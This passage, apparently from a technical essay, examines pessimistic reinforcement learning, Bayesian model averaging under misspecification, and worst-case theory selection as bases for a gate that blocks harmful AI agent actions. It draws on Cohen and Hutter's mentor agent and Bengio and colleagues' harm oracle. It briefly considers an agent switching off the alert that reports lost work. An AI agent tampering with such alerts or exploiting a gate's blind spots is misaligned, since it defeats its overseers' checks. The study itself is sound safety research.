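The pessimistic rule loses as much in the second case as the greedy rule loses in the first. The posterior average, which treats every success rate as equally plausible before seeing the data, gives the right choice in both. But if the established method worked 60% of the time and the others 50%, the posterior average would wrongly select a lucky one, whose expected rate would be 67%, while the lower bound would give the right choice.

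No rule does well on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule, there are problems where its shortfall is arbitrarily many times that of some other rule with a good worst case.

There are still reasons to prefer pessimism. It needs only one good action to have been tried many times, while optimism needs all the worse actions to have been tried many times. If one of eleven actions, picked at random, has a long record, the pessimistic rule has a better guarantee than the optimistic one in at least ten cases out of eleven. In simulations, pessimism also had the best actual results in a larger share of problems as the number of actions grew. Administrators don't choose at random, so pessimism does even better if they repeat what works, and worse if habit has kept them from good methods.

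Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion that favors pessimism. It divides the shortfall by how hard it is to predict the best action's value, even for someone who knows which action is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule stays within a slowly growing limit on every problem, while the greedy and optimistic rules can exceed that limit by any factor. The criterion is strictest where the record covers the best action well. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues uses a similar weighting, because it compares the shortfall with the uncertainty along the best path. This is why Jin and colleagues can find pessimism nearly optimal while Xiao and colleagues find it no better than its rivals without this weighting.

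Someone who cares about the average over all problems has no such reason to be pessimistic. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that picking the action with the highest posterior average reward gives the smallest average shortfall. No other action has a higher expected reward given the data, and this remains true after averaging over all possible datasets. Pessimism can equal that result but never beat it if the prior correctly describes how often each kind of problem occurs.

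### Agents that can change their minds

The rules so far fix a policy before the agent starts work. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that this is a mistake, because an agent keeps receiving evidence while it acts. In one of their examples, a room has four doors and a picture shows which one is unlocked. An agent that misreads the picture goes to a locked door. If its policy depends only on what it currently sees, it will keep pushing at that door for the rest of the episode, whether or not the policy is pessimistic. An adaptive agent tries another door when the first one doesn't open.

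Another example is a driver whose data comes mostly from main roads. A side street looks shorter but has few records, so a pessimistic policy avoids it. An adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if it runs into a problem.

Ghosh and colleagues start from a posterior over the worlds that could have produced the record, and look for the policy with the highest average reward across them. They prove that this policy must in general adapt, and that in some problems the best fixed policy falls far short of it. As the agent acts, it reweights the possible worlds:

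new weight ∝ weight after the record × probability of what the agent has seen since

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this approach treats an unseen action as uncertain instead of assuming it is bad.

The gains in their experiments were modest. After training on data from 1,000 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 79% of new mazes and a conservative one solved 75%, a difference within the reported margins of error. With data from only 200 mazes, they solved 31% and 23%. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on the standard robot tasks relatively minor, and suggest this is because those datasets seldom fit several distinct explanations.

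Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, Neubay, replaces the pessimistic penalty with a posterior over world models, which are networks that predict what each action will lead to. It approximates the posterior by training 100 of these models on the recorded data. The agent then practises in simulated runs, each of which uses one of the 100 models throughout. The agent isn't told which model it is, so it learns to work out from experience what kind of world it is in.

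They illustrate the benefit with two slot machines. The recorded data show that one pays out half the time but include nothing about the other. With a strong enough penalty, an agent always plays the known machine. Neubay's agent tries the unknown one for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. Suppose it spends ten of its 100 turns on the unknown machine and then correctly picks the better one. If the unknown machine pays out 30% of the time, the agent gets two fewer payouts on average than if it had always played the known machine. If the unknown machine pays out 70% of the time, it gets 20 more.

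Neubay was competitive on some of the 33 standard datasets and well behind on others. The table gives average scores. For the robot hand and the mazes, the comparison covers only methods that also learn a world model.

| Tasks | Neubay | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL, 12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL, 9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
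| Mazes (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Neubay achieved the best results to date on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour, where an agent can gain most by departing from the recorded behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 with middling behaviour and moderate coverage. But it was among the best on only 3 of the 15 with middling behaviour and narrow coverage.

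Ni and colleagues also restored the penalty and changed nothing else. On the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets, a small penalty left the average score at about 80, and a heavy one cut it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. On one dataset for the hopping robot, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four mazes where Neubay had any success, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

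Some caution remained after the penalty was removed, because a simulated run still stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the record. Ending runs much earlier made the results far worse, because the agent then had to rely on the network's overoptimistic estimate of everything after the cut-off. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the real test environment, which is common in such benchmarks but impossible when trials in the real environment aren't allowed. They suggest that designers can restore the penalties for safety-critical uses.

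### Estimates too low to learn from

Pessimistic values can also slow learning once an agent starts collecting new data. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained agents offline with conservative Q-learning and then let them continue learning in the environment. Performance dropped at first, and the agents spent much of their new experience relearning what they had known.

Suppose the learned policy earns 80 points, but the conservative estimate is 20. The agent explores a worse action, which earns 40. Because 40 is more than 20, the agent switches to the worse action. Performance recovers only when the old estimate has risen to a realistic level. Nakamoto and colleagues saw performance recover at the same time as the value estimates were corrected.

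Their remedy is to stop pushing a value down once it falls below that of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the record. If the reference policy earns 60 points, the estimate can't fall far below 60, and an action that earns 40 no longer looks attractive. The change takes one line of code, and the resulting method beat the best earlier ones on 9 of 11 tasks. Nakamoto and colleagues call such values calibrated, meaning only that they lie between the reference policy's true value and the learned policy's, so the estimates are still deliberately low.

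A gate that learns from outcomes could make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose archiving a branch does harm 1% of the time, but a pessimistic gate estimates 10%. If the gate then learns from new data that deleting it does harm 4% of the time, and uses that figure without a margin, an agent that chooses the action with the lowest harm estimate will switch from archiving to deleting.

### From low value to high harm

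Applying these results to a gate means replacing value with harm. A lower bound on value becomes an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the lucky action becomes a command that ran once without doing damage. Its observed harm rate is zero, so a gate that relied on observed rates would allow it at any threshold. A gate that used the upper bound would block it until it had a longer record of harmless runs.

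However, the theorems for pessimistic policies guarantee only that a policy will do nearly as well as some other policy, not that it will be safe. Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy will be nearly as good as the best one if the record covers the best policy well. If the least harmful way to clean up a server still destroys somebody's work 4% of the time, a policy that does the same satisfies the theorem. Kumar and colleagues prove that conservative Q-learning gives what they call safe policy improvement, which only means that the new policy is unlikely to earn much less reward than the one that produced the record. If careless administrators produced the record, an equally careless policy could meet this guarantee.

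The condition on the penalty is more useful for a gate than the theorems built on it. If the upper bounds on the probability of harm hold for all actions at once with 95% confidence, then we can be at least 95% confident that no action the gate allows exceeds the harm threshold. But it is hard to ensure that bounds from a neural network are valid.

Reward also combines harm and usefulness in one number. A new way to format a report might save an hour or nothing, and it can't damage anything. A pessimistic policy would rate it lower because its benefit is uncertain, but that is no reason for a gate to block it. A gate's margin should therefore cover only uncertainty about harm.

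The three rules tie only if all lost reward counts equally. In the server example, missing a good method loses 30 points, and so does choosing a bad one. For a gate, a destroyed database may be thousands of times worse than a needless block. That difference breaks the tie in favour of caution, but the threshold formula already accounts for it, so it isn't a separate reason to raise the estimate.

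Adaptive agents do well in these experiments because they can recover from their mistakes. A driver can turn back from a side street, and a simulated robot that falls over starts again. An agent that deletes the only copy of a colleague's work learns too late that the deletion was harmful. The case for trying uncertain actions is therefore strongest where the agent can undo them. A gate could let an agent try an unfamiliar cleanup tool on 20 branches that have tested backups. If the tool fails 20% of the time, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 tries will fail and reveal the problem.

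Pessimism about everything untried can make an agent less safe, because it rules out untried precautions. Suppose administrators have deleted branches 10,000 times without a backup and done harm in 4% of cases. The upper bound on the harm rate is below 6%, so a gate with a 6% threshold allows the deletion. If nobody has ever made a backup first, the upper bound for that procedure is 100%, and the gate blocks it. Xiao and colleagues show that pessimism fails in this situation, where there is plenty of data on bad actions and almost none on good ones. A procedure that the gate always blocks also never acquires a record, so the gate keeps blocking it.

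One solution is to test the precaution on a copy of the server, where 49 harmless runs would bring the 95% upper bound on its chance of harm below 6%. Another is to reason from how the server works. Making a backup adds a copy and removes nothing, so if backups rescue the work nine times out of ten, the chance of harm should fall from 4% to 0.4%. A model of the server can give this estimate before anyone has tried the procedure, but the estimate could be far too low if the model is wrong about how backups fail.

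## What happens to an average over models when none of them is true?

For an action with no record, a gate has to rely on models of how the server works. If it has several models, it doesn't have to pick one. Bayesian model averaging gives each model a posterior weight proportional to

prior weight × probability the model gave to the observed data

and then averages their predictions:

harm estimate = sum over models of (posterior weight × harm probability under that model)

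The 2% estimate for the branch deletion was such an average, taken over two theories about the branches.

### When the average is calibrated

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain that an average over models is optimal if the prior is correct and the average is judged over many worlds drawn from that prior. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with old branches, and a release team still builds from the branches on 50 of them. Deleting the branches on every server would do harm on 40% of those 50, which is 20 servers, or 2% of the total. An estimate of 2% is calibrated across the 1,000 servers but wrong for each one, since the true chance of harm is 40% on the 50 servers and zero on the rest. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) makes the more general point that Bayesian inference is calibrated when averaged over the prior, but usually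 not for any single value of the unknown quantity.

*Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* tested this with simulated evolutionary trees. When the priors exactly matched the simulation's conditions, the average posterior probability of a group of inferences accurately predicted the share that were correct. With vague priors, the two could differ.

Statisticians use the same fact to test their software. They draw a "true" value from the prior, simulate data from it, compute the posterior, and record where the true value falls within it (*Approximate posterior recalibration*, 2026). Over many repetitions, the true values should be spread evenly across the posterior. A gate could pass this test and still be badly wrong about a real server, because the simulated data come from the gate's own models.

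### A thousand log entries and no deletions

In practice the true model is almost never in the set, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. With a small number of models and plenty of data, nearly all the weight therefore goes to the one with the lowest relative entropy, which is the average over the observed data of

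log(true probability / model's probability)

This measures how well a model describes the data in the record. It says nothing about actions that the record doesn't contain.

Suppose a gate has two models of a server, A and B, with equal prior weights. Neither is true, but A describes routine log entries slightly better, giving each one a probability 1.01 times as high as B does. The chance that a deletion does harm is 0.1% under A and 20% under B, and B's figure is correct. The log contains no deletions.

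| Log entries | Odds for A | Average harm estimate for a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.7 to 1 | 5.5% |
| 300 | 20 to 1 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 21,000 to 1 | 0.1% |

A gate with a 5% threshold blocks deletions for the first 112 entries and allows them from then on, although the entries contain no evidence about deletions. The average puts most of its weight on A because A described file reads and test runs better than B did. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that the posterior can concentrate on the nearest model without showing that the model is true.

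Harmful deletions can correct the error only if deletions are common enough in the log. Each harmful deletion is 200 times as probable under B as under A, so two would put B ahead after 1,000 routine entries. But suppose the log grows to 10,000 entries and includes 100 deletions, 20 of which did harm. The deletions multiply the odds for B by about e⁸⁸, but the 9,900 routine entries multiply the odds for A by about e⁹⁸. A is still ahead by 30,000 to 1, and the average is still 0.1%, even though a fifth of the recorded deletions did harm. As long as deletions make up less than about 1.1% of the log, A's lead keeps growing. Jewson notes that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally cannot fix misspecification.

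Counting the harmful deletions would reveal the problem at once. Testing calibration within groups would too, if deletions were one of the groups.

### Certainty that changes with the sample

Published analyses show the same misplaced confidence. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had a posterior probability of 99%. They resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35% of the resamples, one version had a probability above 99%, but five different versions reached that level at least once. The original study had continued its analysis with a version whose probability was 1%.

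Oelrich and colleagues worked out that, in linear regression, the odds swing most from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has many adjustable parameters that the others lack, and when they underestimate how variable the data are. A gate that compares a few sharply different theories about a server meets the first condition. Adding many intermediate models would help, but few people have time to write them.

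### Easy cases that mislead

In both logs, the posterior at least settles on the model nearest to the truth over the recorded data. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that a posterior can fail to do this.

Grünwald and Langford's problem has one good classifier, which is wrong on 20% of examples, and infinitely many bad ones. Examples are either easy or hard. Each bad classifier is always right on the easy ones and guesses on the hard ones, so its overall error rate is up to about 36%. To apply Bayes' rule, they made the standard assumption that a classifier is equally likely to err on every example, which is false here.

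With so many bad classifiers, there is always one that has been right on every hard example so far by chance. The posterior gives it more weight than the good classifier, which is wrong on 20% of examples. More data will reveal the bad classifier's errors, but by then another will have been right by chance on every hard example. However much data arrives, the Bayesian classifier is wrong on about 36% of new examples instead of 20%.

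The proof needs infinitely many classifiers and a prior that falls slowly along the list. With a simple enough set, the posterior would find the good one. Grünwald and Langford also show that another method always succeeds in the long run. It picks the classifier with the lowest value of

observed error rate + √((ln(1/prior weight) + ln m) / 2m)

where m is the number of examples. This is an upper bound on the classifier's error rate, and it is high for the lucky classifiers because they have tiny prior weights. Here a pessimistic estimate works where the posterior average fails, although the pessimism concerns how good a model is and not how harmful an action is.

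Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar failure in ordinary curve fitting (*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, 2014). In their simplest experiment, a coin toss decides each data point. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is random noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero. The candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, which all assume the same amount of noise everywhere.

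After 100 points the Bayesian average was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the posterior moved to ever more complex models as the data grew, although the simplest model was best and had a substantial prior weight. The exact points caused this. A curve that bends towards the noisy points allows a lower estimate of the overall noise, which makes the fifty or so exact points far more probable under the model. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the exact points, standard Bayesian averaging worked very well.

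The average can even do better than the best single model on the logarithmic score, which rewards high probabilities for what happened, while predicting y worse. An agent's log may resemble the data Grünwald and van Ommen used, since it may contain thousands of file reads that always succeed and a few actions whose results vary. But their data were artificial, and they say that whether real data behave this way needs further study.

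### Neural networks on unfamiliar inputs

Averaging over models can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Many expected it to help most there, because models that agree on the training data could disagree on such inputs and so reveal uncertainty. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, studied Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of a network's weights. They used a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. On ordinary test images, the average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

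For example, in pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them never affect the network's output during training. The training data contain no information about these weights, and the posterior leaves them as random as they were under the prior. If noise lights up the corners in a test image, a network drawn from the posterior multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result on. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so a single network trained that way ignores the corners.

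This failure differs from the one in the server log because the set contains a good model, as the single network shows, but the posterior stays too spread out to favour it. A gate could have the same problem if its training records all came from test servers, because the weights on a "production" flag would then remain arbitrary. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small wherever the training data don't vary.

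Later work has been more favourable to averaging. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the prior depend on the input, so that uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data. It reports that this gives better accuracy and calibration than existing methods, but fitting the prior requires examples of shifted data as well as ordinary data.

In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared nine approximate methods on recordings of sleeping rodents. They trained two kinds of network on ordinary mice and tested them on five other groups, which differed in laboratory, genes or species. On familiar data, averaging raised F1 by at most 2.2 points. On the shifted groups, the best methods raised F1 from 76.0 to 82.5 for one network and from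 77.1 to 79.7 for the other. These methods also cut the Brier score by a third and an eighth respectively, while temperature scaling hardly helped.

The strongest methods combined ten networks trained from different random starting points and gave them equal weights, so the data could not shift all the weight to one network. Even so, Sørensen and colleagues say it is unsettled whether approximate averaging in general makes networks more reliable under shift. Some of the methods made the networks underconfident, and none consistently made them better at identifying recordings on which human experts disagreed.

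### Repairs and what they assume

One repair is to make the posterior learn more slowly. Tempering raises the probability that each model gave to the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

weight ∝ prior weight × (probability of the data)^η

With η at 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η at 0 the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, sets η by checking how well the posterior predicts each observation from the earlier ones. In the polynomial experiment it set η to about 0.4, and the resulting predictions were very good.

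Tempering would help the gate only a little. With η at 0.4, the odds for A after 1,000 routine entries are 54 to 1 instead of 21,000 to 1, and the estimate for a deletion rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, but it is back at 0.1% after 2,500 entries. SafeBayes might not even slow the updating, because it tends to set a low learning rate when the posterior fails to settle, and here the posterior settles quickly on A.

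Some neural networks need the opposite treatment. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that agents trained with Bayesian Q-learning performed better when the posterior was sharper than Bayes' rule allows. Researchers disagree about whether bad priors or bad likelihoods cause this. The paper also cites a proof that, with enough data and under certain other conditions, tempering doesn't affect predictive performance.

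Stacking replaces the posterior weights altogether. Yao and colleagues leave out each observation in turn, fit every model to the rest, and choose the weights that maximise

sum over observations of log(weighted average of the models' probabilities for the one left out)

Stacking chooses the weights that make the blended prediction most accurate, whereas posterior weights favor the single model that best explains the whole record. On the log with 100 deletions, stacking gives B a weight of 17%, which raises the estimate for a deletion to 3.5%. That is still far below 20%, because the same weights apply to file reads and deletions. On the log without deletions, A predicts every entry better than B, so stacking gives A all the weight.

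In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of weights on models that a language model wrote as programs. It wrote 250 programs to predict US counties' losses from hurricanes, 250 for floods and 250 for wildfires. With 20 counties to learn from, Bayesian averaging gave one program at least 99.8% of the weight in each task. Stacking divided most of the weight between two programs in each task, and for hurricanes neither was the one that averaging had chosen. The two methods still predicted losses in the ten held-out counties about equally well. Stacking's weights reflected some uncertainty about which program to use, but Bhide and colleagues say they haven't shown that the weights measure the true uncertainty.

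A gate can also score the models on what matters to the user. Jewson describes methods that replace the probability of the data with a loss function, such as the number of classification errors. A gate could score A and B only on how well they predict whether deletions do harm. With 20 harms in 100 deletions, B would get almost all the weight and the estimate would be 20%. With no deletions in the log, both models would keep their prior weights and the estimate would stay at 10%. But this scoring ignores how well the models describe routine entries, which is evidence about deletions if A describes those entries better because it has a better account of the backups.

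Another approach keeps the estimate and corrects the range around it. When the model is misspecified, a range that should contain the right value with 95% probability may do so more or less often. Jewson reviews ways to correct this, either by tuning the learning rate until ranges contain the value at the stated rate, or by matching the spread the estimate would have over repeated samples. But the corrected ranges are designed to contain the best value available within the wrong model. If A's best-fitting harm rate is 0.1%, a corrected range around it need not be near 20%.

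A weighted average of the models' predictions can't exceed the highest of them. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed models is right, could raise the estimate above that limit. If the catch-all has a fixed weight of 1% and a harm rate of 50%, it adds about half a percentage point to every estimate, for file reads as well as deletions, so it acts as a uniform margin. If its weight follows Bayes' rule instead, it has to assign probabilities to the data, and a vague hypothesis does this badly. If it gives each routine entry half the probability that A does, its weight falls from 1% to below one in a million after 14 entries.

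*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends something more useful, to keep checking whether even the favoured model fits. A predicts 0.1 harmful deletions in 100. If 20 are observed, A is wrong about deletions, however far ahead of B it is, and the gate could stop relying on A for them. This check also requires some deletions in the record.

### Does pessimism help?

The table shows the estimate for a deletion, whose true chance of harm is 20%, under each rule.

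| Rule | 1,000 entries, no deletions | 10,000 entries, 100 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tempered average (η = 0.4) | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Average with 1% on a catch-all | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Stacking | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Average weighted by deletions only | 10% | 20% |
| Highest estimate of either model | 20% | 20% |

Taking the highest estimate works on both logs because B contains the warning, but it works only if B stays in the set. After 1,000 routine entries, B's posterior weight is about 0.005%, so a gate that considers only theories with a weight of at least 0.01% has already discarded it. A pessimistic rule that measures plausibility by posterior weight therefore has the same error as the posterior. B should stay in the set until evidence about deletions counts against it.

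Multiplying the posterior average by five gives 0.5%, so a gate with a 1% threshold would still allow the action. Weighting the models by the relevant evidence gives 10% or 20% without deliberate pessimism.

If no model includes the cause of a harm, using the highest estimate doesn't protect against it. Suppose that deleting a branch triggers an automatic job that also deletes its latest backup, and that neither model includes this job. The true chance of harm is 20%, but A's estimate is now 0.1% and B's is 0.3%, so even the higher one is far too low. The harm bounds that Bengio and colleagues derive from a committee of theories would not help either, because they rely on one of the theories being true. Multiplying B's estimate by 17 would put it above a 5% threshold, but nobody would have a reason to choose that multiplier without already knowing about the job.

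An upper bound based only on counts doesn't depend on a theory of the server, so it would block the deletion until there were enough harmless trials. But trials on a copy of the server won't reveal the danger if the copy doesn't run the job that deletes the backups.

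## Should the gate believe the most alarming theory that is still plausible?

Even if the gate gives the true theory some weight above zero, it still needs a rule for how probable a theory must be to count. If it considers only the most probable theories, it may leave out the true one, but if it considers every theory with any weight, almost any action will look too harmful under at least one of them.

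### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies such a rule to a whole agent. The agent learns from rewards and keeps a posterior over world-models, which give the probability of each observation and reward after any action. Before acting, the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a share β. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest. With β at 95%, it ignores less than 5% of the posterior weight.

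Without help, such an agent would hardly try anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose actions on the agent's behalf. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and uses them to calculate what the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan is worth zero in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

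Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, including events that the designers can't describe. For example, if the event is the loss of a production database, one of the agent's models matches the true model exactly until the loss and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before the loss, both models give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes this warning model into account. Under the warning model, an action that loses the database has zero value, so the agent picks another action or leaves the choice to the mentor.

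The chance that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is then at most

(1 − β) / (prior weight of the warning model)

If that weight is one in 1,000, keeping the chance to 5% requires a β of 99.995%. A lower β would be enough if the mentor ran the system for a while first, because the record would raise the true model's weight, and the warning model's weight would rise in proportion.

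The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that a program could recognise the event within certain limits on time and memory. The mentor must also be trustworthy, since the result doesn't cover events the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter don't say when the agent will match the mentor, and they say the agent is practical only with very simple sets of models. Their result shows what pessimism could achieve with unlimited computing power. How much of it would hold for an approximation is an open question.

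Even an extremely pessimistic agent can do better than copying its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

### Picking one cautious theory

A gate needs only an upper bound on the true probability of harm, because it doesn't plan for rewards. The highest estimate among the theories considered in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* is such a bound, but Bengio and colleagues also need a rule for excluding the least credible theories.

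Suppose there are three theories about the branches: that they are abandoned, that a colleague has unfinished work on one of them, and that a release team builds from them every night.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm estimate | Weight × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Unfinished work | 0.08 | 5% | 0.40% |
| Nightly builds | 0.02 | 90% | 1.80% |

The last column adds up to the posterior average, about 2.3%. The nightly-builds theory contributes more than three-quarters of that average, although it has only 2% of the weight.

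For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues use the theory with the largest product of weight times harm estimate. Here that is the nightly-builds theory, so the gate would act on an estimate of 90%. They prove that, with enough data, the chosen theory's estimate is never below the true probability of harm. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest weight. From then on, the chosen theory has no more weight than the true theory but at least as large a product, so its harm estimate must be at least as high.

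Nobody can tell when there is enough data. Suppose the release team does build from the branches, but a quiet month has cut the weight of that theory to 0.05%. Its product is then 0.045%, which is smaller than the unfinished-work theory's, so the gate would act on an estimate of 5% when the true figure is 90%. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only what happens eventually. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, since what it sees today depends on what it did yesterday.

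### How far the weight of the true theory can fall

Bengio and colleagues deal with dependent observations by putting a limit on how misleading the evidence can be. Suppose the true theory gives an 80% chance that the server log shows activity on a given day, and a rival gives 40%. Both start with a weight of one half. An active day raises the weight of the true theory to 2/3, and a quiet day lowers it to 1/4.

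Now take one divided by that weight. It starts at 2 and moves to 1.5 after an active day or 4 after a quiet one. Its average after one day is

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2

which is where it started. In general this quantity never rises on average, whatever the theories are and however the observations depend on one another. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

Bengio and colleagues use the analogy of a share price that nobody can expect to profit from, where a twentyfold rise in the price corresponds to a twentyfold fall in the true theory's weight. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the share and selling it if that happened. The chance must therefore be 5% or less, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's weight never drops below a twentieth of its prior value, however long the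 gate runs. More generally, for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the weight ever drops below δ times its prior value is at most δ.

The gate can use this floor to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps a theory if

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weight of all more probable theories)

The ratio of the two weights is 1 for the theory that the branches are abandoned, about 0.082 (0.08/0.98) for the unfinished-work theory, and 0.02 for the nightly-builds theory. The gate then acts on the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. The table shows the result with a threshold of 3%.

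| Rule | Theories kept | Harm estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | all three | 2.3% | allow |
| Worst case, α = 0.1 | abandoned | 0.1% | allow |
| Worst case, α = 0.05 | abandoned, unfinished work | 5% | block |
| Worst case, α = 0.01 | all three | 90% | block |

When α is 0.1, the worst-case rule is less cautious than the average because the gate has discarded both theories that suggest danger. The rule is pessimistic only if α is small.

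By the final theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. The highest estimate in the set is then never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any step.

This guarantee holds only if the gate considers even very unlikely theories. If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.001 and the team accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.00005. The gate then has to consider any theory with more than about one part in 20,000 of the weight.

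The team also doesn't know the prior weight of the true theory, because it doesn't know which theory is true. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues recommend a prior that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the true theory takes 20 bits more than the simplest one, its prior weight is at most about one in a million, and α must be below about one in 20 million. Every additional ten bits divides that limit by 1,024.

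The oracle paper also gives a simpler bound that doesn't require a set of plausible theories. To compute it, multiply each theory's weight by its estimate, take the largest product, and divide that by δ times the prior weight of the true theory. For the branches, this gives 1.8% divided by 0.00005, or 36,000%, which is not a useful bound because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

### Warnings that no evidence removes

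Suppose the gate has learned nearly everything about the server, and the true theory has almost all the weight. For any untried action, there is a rival theory that matches the true one on everything so far but predicts that the action is certain to do harm. If describing the exception takes ten extra bits, the rival has about a thousandth of the weight and adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the posterior average chance of harm. But a worst-case gate with α at 0.00005 keeps the rival, so it estimates the chance of harm at 100%.

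More observations of other actions don't help, because both theories fit them equally well. Bengio and colleagues put this first among the open problems in the oracle paper. They point out that however much data is collected, some simple theories may still predict harm from harmless actions, and they have no bound on how much useful work this would prevent.

Such a rival plays the same role as Cohen and Hutter's warning model, so it produces both the safety and the excessive caution. Cohen and Hutter's agent can make progress because the mentor tries things first, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor might help a gate too. For example, an administrator could do the new kind of cleanup by hand. If it did no harm, that would rule out any theory under which harm was certain.

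Milder rivals take longer to remove. A theory that gives the cleanup a 50% chance of harm loses half its weight relative to the true theory with each harmless demonstration, so one that starts at a thousandth of the weight drops out after five. A theory that gives it a 5% chance takes 58. If the threshold is 3% and all the rivals start at about a thousandth of the weight, the gate allows the action after about 98 harmless demonstrations. A 95% upper confidence bound based on counting alone would require 99. For an action that is new in every respect, using the theories may save hardly any testing.

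Some warnings should be kept even though no evidence can confirm or rule them out. Suppose an agent could switch off the alert that reports lost work. One theory defines harm as somebody losing work, and another defines it as the alert going off. As long as the alert is reliable, both theories fit the record equally well. A posterior average therefore depends on how the prior divided the weight between them, and no amount of such data will correct a bad division. If α is small enough, a worst-case gate very probably keeps both theories. If the theory about lost work also counts tampering with the alert as harm, the gate can block the agent's first attempt to switch it off.

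### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their gates on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The agent can see each lever's ten features, which are coded as zeros and ones. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. A lever's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each actual reward varies randomly around this average. The agent learns about the hidden list from its rewards and tends to pull the levers that it expects to give the highest rewards.

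The machine explodes if any single reward exceeds the best lever's average reward. Seeking high rewards therefore conflicts with safety, much as a user's wish for profit can. An episode ends after an explosion, after 25 steps, or when the gate blocks all ten levers.

The team compared four kinds of gate over 10,000 episodes for each setting. One used the true probability of an explosion, which would not be available to a real gate. The other three used, respectively, the posterior average, the worst case in the plausible set, and the single theory with the largest product of weight and harm.

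The gate with the true probabilities prevented nearly all explosions when the threshold was low, but explosions were common when it was 10%. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 93%. Even with perfect estimates, a threshold can be too loose for the length of the task.

The posterior average also prevented explosions when the threshold was low and allowed many when it was high. It generally earned less than the gate with the true probabilities. The worst-case gate blocked little when α was near 1, and the machine often exploded. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes a little better or worse. The largest-product gate was about as restrictive as a worst-case gate with a small α.

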